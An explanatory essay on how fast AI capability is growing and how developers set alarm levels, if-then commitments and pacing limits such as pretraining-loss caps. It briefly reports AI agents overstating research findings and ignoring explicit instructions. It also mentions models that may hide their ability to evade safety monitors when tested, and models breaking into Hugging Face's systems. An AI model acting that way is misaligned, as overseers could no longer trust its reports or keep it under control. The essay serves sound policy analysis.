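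People who followed only released models could not see some of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

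Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has really doubled the pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation starts from the fact that AI capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale the two rates add:

g = c + s,

where g is the growth rate of overall capability, c the growth rate of training compute and s that of algorithmic efficiency. If g doubles and c stays the same, s has to rise from s to 2s + c. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithmic progress must have tripled. If compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, it must be 2.5 times as fast.

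Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster work does not speed up algorithmic progress by the same factor. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In that model, tripling algorithmic progress without extra computing takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much, and raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold.

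This calculation is very sensitive to the assumed speedup in progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the figure METR got when it included other developers, the same equations imply only about three times as much labour. The informal estimates by staff only weakly support the higher number, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. With a first doubling time of d, and each doubling taking a fraction q of the time of the one before, n doublings take

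d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

In the earlier invented example, a dangerous level was four doublings away and each took six months, so the wait was 24 months. If each doubling instead takes 80% as long as the one before, the wait is about 18 months. For a level eight doublings away, the wait falls from 48 months to about 25. The acceleration therefore shortens long waits far more than short ones. The formula also implies that any number of doublings would fit into 30 months, which can't be literally true because something such as computing power would run out first. Cotra says that extrapolating the acceleration naively implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the published report.

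Outside warnings can also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view on 5 November, almost four months later. That is long enough for time horizons to double, according to METR's latest estimate of the doubling time.

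#### A single speed-up at each company?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but that speed-up came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same amount, and progress is not now four times as fast as it was originally. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

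dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also finds that METR's chart allows other readings. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old rate, fits the points quite well. dprkay lists hiring as another possible cause. One Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which the company redacted. dprkay still thinks that progress may now be about twice as fast, but suspects that it reached this rate only recently.

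The coming year should help show which of these explanations is right. If each company's progress sped up only once, Anthropic's scores will keep rising at about the new rate. If AI is compounding its own progress, Anthropic's scores will rise even faster, and so should those of other developers whose staff have equally good models. Until then, a forecaster can calculate one date by assuming the new rate stays constant and another by assuming it keeps rising, both of which are earlier than the date the old trend gives.

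#### How well AI does research by itself

Tests of AI systems working alone are evidence against very fast compounding. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They also already had information about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about their ability to invent one.

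*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar weaknesses in two agents that worked on longer projects. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When reviewers criticised the results, the agents added caveats and kept pursuing unpromising approaches. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how much to write.

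These results do not contradict METR's, because AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. If writing code and running experiments used to fill 80% of a researcher's time, and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work five times as fast. To work ten times as fast, researchers would have to spend no more than a tenth of their former time on everything that AI can't do, including choosing problems and noticing when an approach has failed. Agents are so poor at both, which suggests that Cotra's tenfold figure may be too high. But Anthropic's staff use unreleased models and can spend far more on computing than most outside testers.

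Projections that assume rapid automation can also overshoot. Naam compares the original *AI 2027* scenario with what OpenAI and Google report about the work AI does inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times as long as those the companies report. Part of that difference arises because tests are tidier than real work, but it is still a reason not to assume that all surprises will be in the same direction.

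### How quickly capability turns into effects

A faster rise in ability need not mean an equally fast rise in harm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue a version of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A company that gets a better model still has to reorganise work around it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

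This argument mainly addresses the fourth premise of the two-step method, that a system at level Y would permit catastrophic harm. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. Because most known trends come from checkable tasks, this gap is a reason to be careful about which ability a trend measures.

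The view is most convincing for effects that depend on many organisations adopting AI, such as mass unemployment or faster economic growth. Forecasters who expected little change in GDP or employment by now were right, even though scores on ability tests rose much faster than most of them predicted. The view is less convincing for harms that need only a few people. A criminal group can use a new model to break into computers without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so without any organisation deciding to adopt them for that purpose.

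Slow organisational change can also increase the danger, because it slows defenders too. If a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, an attacker might be able to exploit them within days, while a hospital may need months to test and install the repairs. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to adapt slowly, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, work to strengthen hospitals, power companies and laboratories has to begin well before a model can attack them.

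## Deciding before the dangerous model exists

Serious precautions take months to prepare, so a developer that waits until a model is dangerous will probably finish them too late. Most leading developers have therefore published policies that link particular test results to particular precautions. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began to discuss shared limits on development itself.

### If-then commitments

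In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have precaution Y in place before going further if a model shows ability X. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, gives typical examples. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to make it reliably refuse such requests, and also protect its weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. If a model could automate AI research, the developer might need security strong enough to keep out a hostile state, which may not be possible yet. A developer that isn't ready to take the precaution stops improving its models until it is.

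As with Carlini's if-then statements, people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment. A sceptic expects never to have to act on it, while someone who predicts dangerous abilities next year expects the precautions to start then. They only need to agree on which ability would be dangerous and how to test for it.

Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen these policies change companies' priorities. Managers tend to treat security and safety as separate from the work that brings in new products. But if a policy doesn't allow the next model to go ahead without better security, a shortage of security staff could hold up the whole company, so managers hire more. By February 2025, as many as 20 companies had signed a pledge from a summit in Seoul to write such policies.

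Preparing for a condition that may never come true is still a burden, especially for small companies. One person told Painter that a 30-person team might have to stop its research and put everyone on security to meet the requirements.

At first, developers could mostly argue that their models were too weak to meet the condition. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, explains why researchers expected this argument to fail. LAB-Bench, a biology test, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' score of 79%. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was about right for biology. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their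 tests could no longer rule out that their models could help novices.

Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to show that its precautions work. In control tests, for example, people devise strategies that a hostile model might use and check whether the precautions stop them. Such evidence replaces capability tests only at thresholds the model has already reached. For more dangerous abilities, developers still depend on showing that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

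### How early the alarm must sound

The pace of AI progress matters because developers can't take every precaution immediately. They have to act before models reach a dangerous level of ability, and the faster ability grows, the further below that level they have to act.

Let T be the threshold, d the doubling time, a the number of months the precautions take to prepare, and b the number of months between tests. In the worst case, ability passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer finds out b months later and then needs another a months. During that time the ability grows by a factor of 2^((a+b)/d). For the precautions to be ready when ability reaches T, the alarm must sound at

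A = T / 2^((a+b)/d).

The safety margin is the distance between A and T. Suppose T is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, though nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that level. If precautions take 4 months and tests run every 6 months, the developer has to allow for 10 months of growth.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7-fold | 59 hours |
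| 3.6 months | 6.9-fold | 23 hours |

A model with a time horizon of 40 hours passes under the first trend and sets off the alarm under the second. Both doubling times come from METR, and 40 hours is roughly its figure for GPT-6 Astra. Two developers who accept the same test result and threshold could therefore make opposite decisions.

Choosing the growth rate is hard even with good data. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models were improving on its own version of Epoch AI's index. The rate is 28.8 points a year if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 67.4 if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6. The index rises in a straight line, so a safety margin can be expressed in points, and a margin covering ten months of growth would be 24 points at the first rate and 56 at the second. The higher rate is much less reliable because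 it depends on a single jump over two months, but a developer that ignored it would be assuming the jump was a one-off.

More frequent testing makes the choice of trend matter less. With monthly tests, the alarm level under the 3.6-month trend rises from 23 hours to 61, slightly higher than the level for six-monthly tests under the slower trend. Slow precautions lower the alarm level. If better security takes a year to build and tests run every six months, the level under the same 3.6-month trend falls to 5 hours. Each precaution therefore needs its own alarm level, with lower levels for precautions that take longer to put in place.

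The alarm level also has to allow for measurement error and accelerating progress. If a model's true time horizon could be twice the measured one, the alarm level falls from 23 hours to about 12. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 80% as long as the one before, it falls from 23 hours to about 13, even with perfect measurement.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. If one training run could take a model from below the alarm level to above T, the developer has to decide before starting the run.

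### What the companies and the EU require

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers behind the leaders. Before scaling up its best model, a developer has to argue from test results and trends that the next one will not cross a threshold before the necessary precautions are in place, and an outside organisation has to approve the argument. The developer tests at least every six months, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) has grown fourfold since the last model it tested. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it halts development. The template is not binding, and METR warns that this part may be too weak for the leading companies.

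The leading companies' early policies used similar multiples. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed to set the warning threshold sixfold below the dangerous level. A model's effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests and still leave a 1.5-fold margin for the company to respond. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test at every sixfold increase. These rules are no longer in force, and the later policies rely more on judgement.

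Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. It published one that month and another in August. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and to run lighter tests at points they choose. Ability grows 1.8-fold in six months if it doubles every seven months, and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months, so a schedule that was reasonable in early 2025 now allows much more growth between reports.

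Google DeepMind's approach to margins is the closest to the formula. Its 2025 framework uses alert levels meant to warn when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or move the alert level if faster progress makes the margin too small. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. High can therefore serve as an early warning for Critical, if models spend long enough between the two levels.

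The EU code, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about both margins and forecasts. Developers must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and explain their assumptions. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer could justify either the 59-hour or the 23-hour alarm, depending on the doubling time it assumes.

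Product safety standards in other industries generally define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but a capability threshold specifies neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that emerging AI safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. A developer that also estimated how likely an attack is at level T could compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

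### A biology decision

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment about Mythos 5.2 in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance.

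His doubt is reasonable because the safety margin formula needs figures that nobody has for novel weapons. Models have saturated many written biology tests, and trials with novices measure help with known procedures. Calculating a doubling time would require a series of comparable results on inventing something new, which nobody has. Anthropic can judge that a model is below the threshold, but it is much harder to tell whether the model is a year or a single training run away from it.

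Mowshowitz had made a similar criticism nine months earlier in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He approved of that model's release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. Correct decisions about models well below a threshold are weak evidence that the process works, because even a poor test would have given the same answer. The process matters most for a model close to the threshold.

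### Pacing development by measured limits

Developers could also gain time by slowing down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). In the formula, slower progress means a longer doubling time, so the alarm can sound closer to the threshold.

Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring the limit by pretraining loss, which different developers could use as a shared measure. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

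Loss has advantages for this purpose because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, and it doesn't saturate as ordinary tests do. A limit on computing power alone would miss a great deal. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

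Choosing where to set the limit is much harder. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss can therefore give people more time before unknown abilities appear, but it can't replace tests for known ones.

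In a reply on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomes the data and wants to work on shared measures, but lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

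| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, and a limit meant to keep models below a dangerous level needs an upper bound.

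The second drawback is that developers could cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. It would be harder to notice a model that gave a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one correct token in every thousand. This would add about 0.046 to its average loss, enough to hide more than three months of progress at OpenAI's rate since February, according to the trend fitted by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden ability.

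The third drawback Kaplan sees in limiting only pretraining is that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models less safe at a given level of ability.

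Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, a company that splits it into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.70 per token and one that splits it into 1,300 reports 0.54. Anthropic would look closer to the limit without having a better model, so it has a commercial reason to object to a crude version of the plan. Developers could instead report their loss per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make.

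A more lasting problem is that developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them while the limit holds, as Lorica also notes. If they lifted the limit, or if one company broke it, a year of discoveries could go into a single model. This would cause the kind of sudden jump in capabilities that makes projections fail. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in algorithms too. They still favour Pachocki's plan as it stands, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and a weak standard can be a starting point for a stronger one.

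Kaplan instead proposes tracking three other measures alongside loss: models' overall ability after all their training, their ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the companies would check the results. These measures relate to the danger more directly than loss does, but they have weaknesses. A model may hide its ability to evade monitors if it recognises that it is being tested. The research speed-up is very hard to measure, and reasonable analyses of its size at Anthropic disagree widely. Cheating on all the measures would at least be harder than cheating on one.

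A related plan would slow how quickly each model can help build the next. Faisal reports that Amodei wants developers to wait a set number of days after training before they use a frontier-advancing model for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed speed limits as part of possible legislation that would also include risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. Late that month, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. That is enough time for a round of tests, but far less than the year a major security upgrade might take.

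### Early alarms and late ones

An alarm set at a low level will sometimes sound long before any danger, and one set at a high level may sound too late. The two alarm levels in the 160-hour example show how to weigh these errors. Suppose a developer thinks that doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months are equally likely, and that its model could cross the alarm level at any point between tests.

If the developer chooses 59 hours and the faster trend is right, the precautions come too late in about 81% of cases, and the average exposure is two months. If it chooses 23 hours and the slower trend is right, the precautions are ready about a year before the model reaches the threshold, instead of three months before with the 59-hour alarm. Averaged over both trends, the lower alarm means about six more months of early precautions and one less month of exposure. It is the better choice if a month of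 exposure is more than about six times as bad as a month of early precautions.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the precautions cost $50 million a month. The lower alarm is then worth it if the chance of catastrophe during an unprotected month is above 0.3%. If the precaution is to halt development at a cost of $5 billion a month, the chance would have to be above 30%. These figures are invented, but they suggest using more than one alarm. A low alarm could trigger cheap, easily reversed steps, such as monthly tests and a restricted release, and start the slow work on security, while only a higher alarm would halt development.

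False alarms can also make people stop listening. After three false alarms, a developer may find it hard to get staff or politicians to act on a fourth. It can reduce this problem by explaining beforehand that an early alarm means "prepare" and stating what result would cancel it.

A developer that halts does little to reduce the risk if other companies already offer equally dangerous models, and it may lose the chance to build defences. According to Painter, the first proposals for if-then commitments had an escape clause that let a developer continue if it believed that the risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. The developer would then have to alert the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was real and present. Without those duties, any company under pressure could use the clause as an excuse, since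 it would judge its rivals' models as well as its own. Painter wanted clearer rules on what the duties involve.

### What outsiders need to check the decision

"Our tests found no dangerous capability" is not enough for anyone outside the company to check. Painter distinguishes a general exploration of what a model can do from a claim to have found its limit. To support such a claim, testers have to make the tasks harder until the model fails despite their best efforts. A developer should say which of these it has done. It should also publish:

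- the threshold, the harm it stands for and the reasons for placing it there
- the test results with their uncertainty, including the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts
- the growth rate it used, the data behind it and the alarm level under other plausible rates
- the time between tests and the time each precaution takes to prepare
- the date of the latest results and the strongest model they cover, including models it hasn't released.

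METR's template usefully makes the margin public. The developer publishes one score below which it is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability, and another that it would expect from a model that has it. Outsiders can then check whether the gap between them is larger than how much scores are likely to rise between tests. The template also calls for a schedule of planned security improvements, which outsiders can compare with the date when a model is projected to have the dangerous ability.

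The age of test results matters more as progress speeds up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. If the next report came six months later, people would by then be relying on results seven months old. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, ability could have grown almost fourfold in that time. The same report shows why results for unreleased models belong in the record. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

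Developers can't publish everything, since details of a biology test might help an attacker, but outside reviewers can examine that material in private. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.
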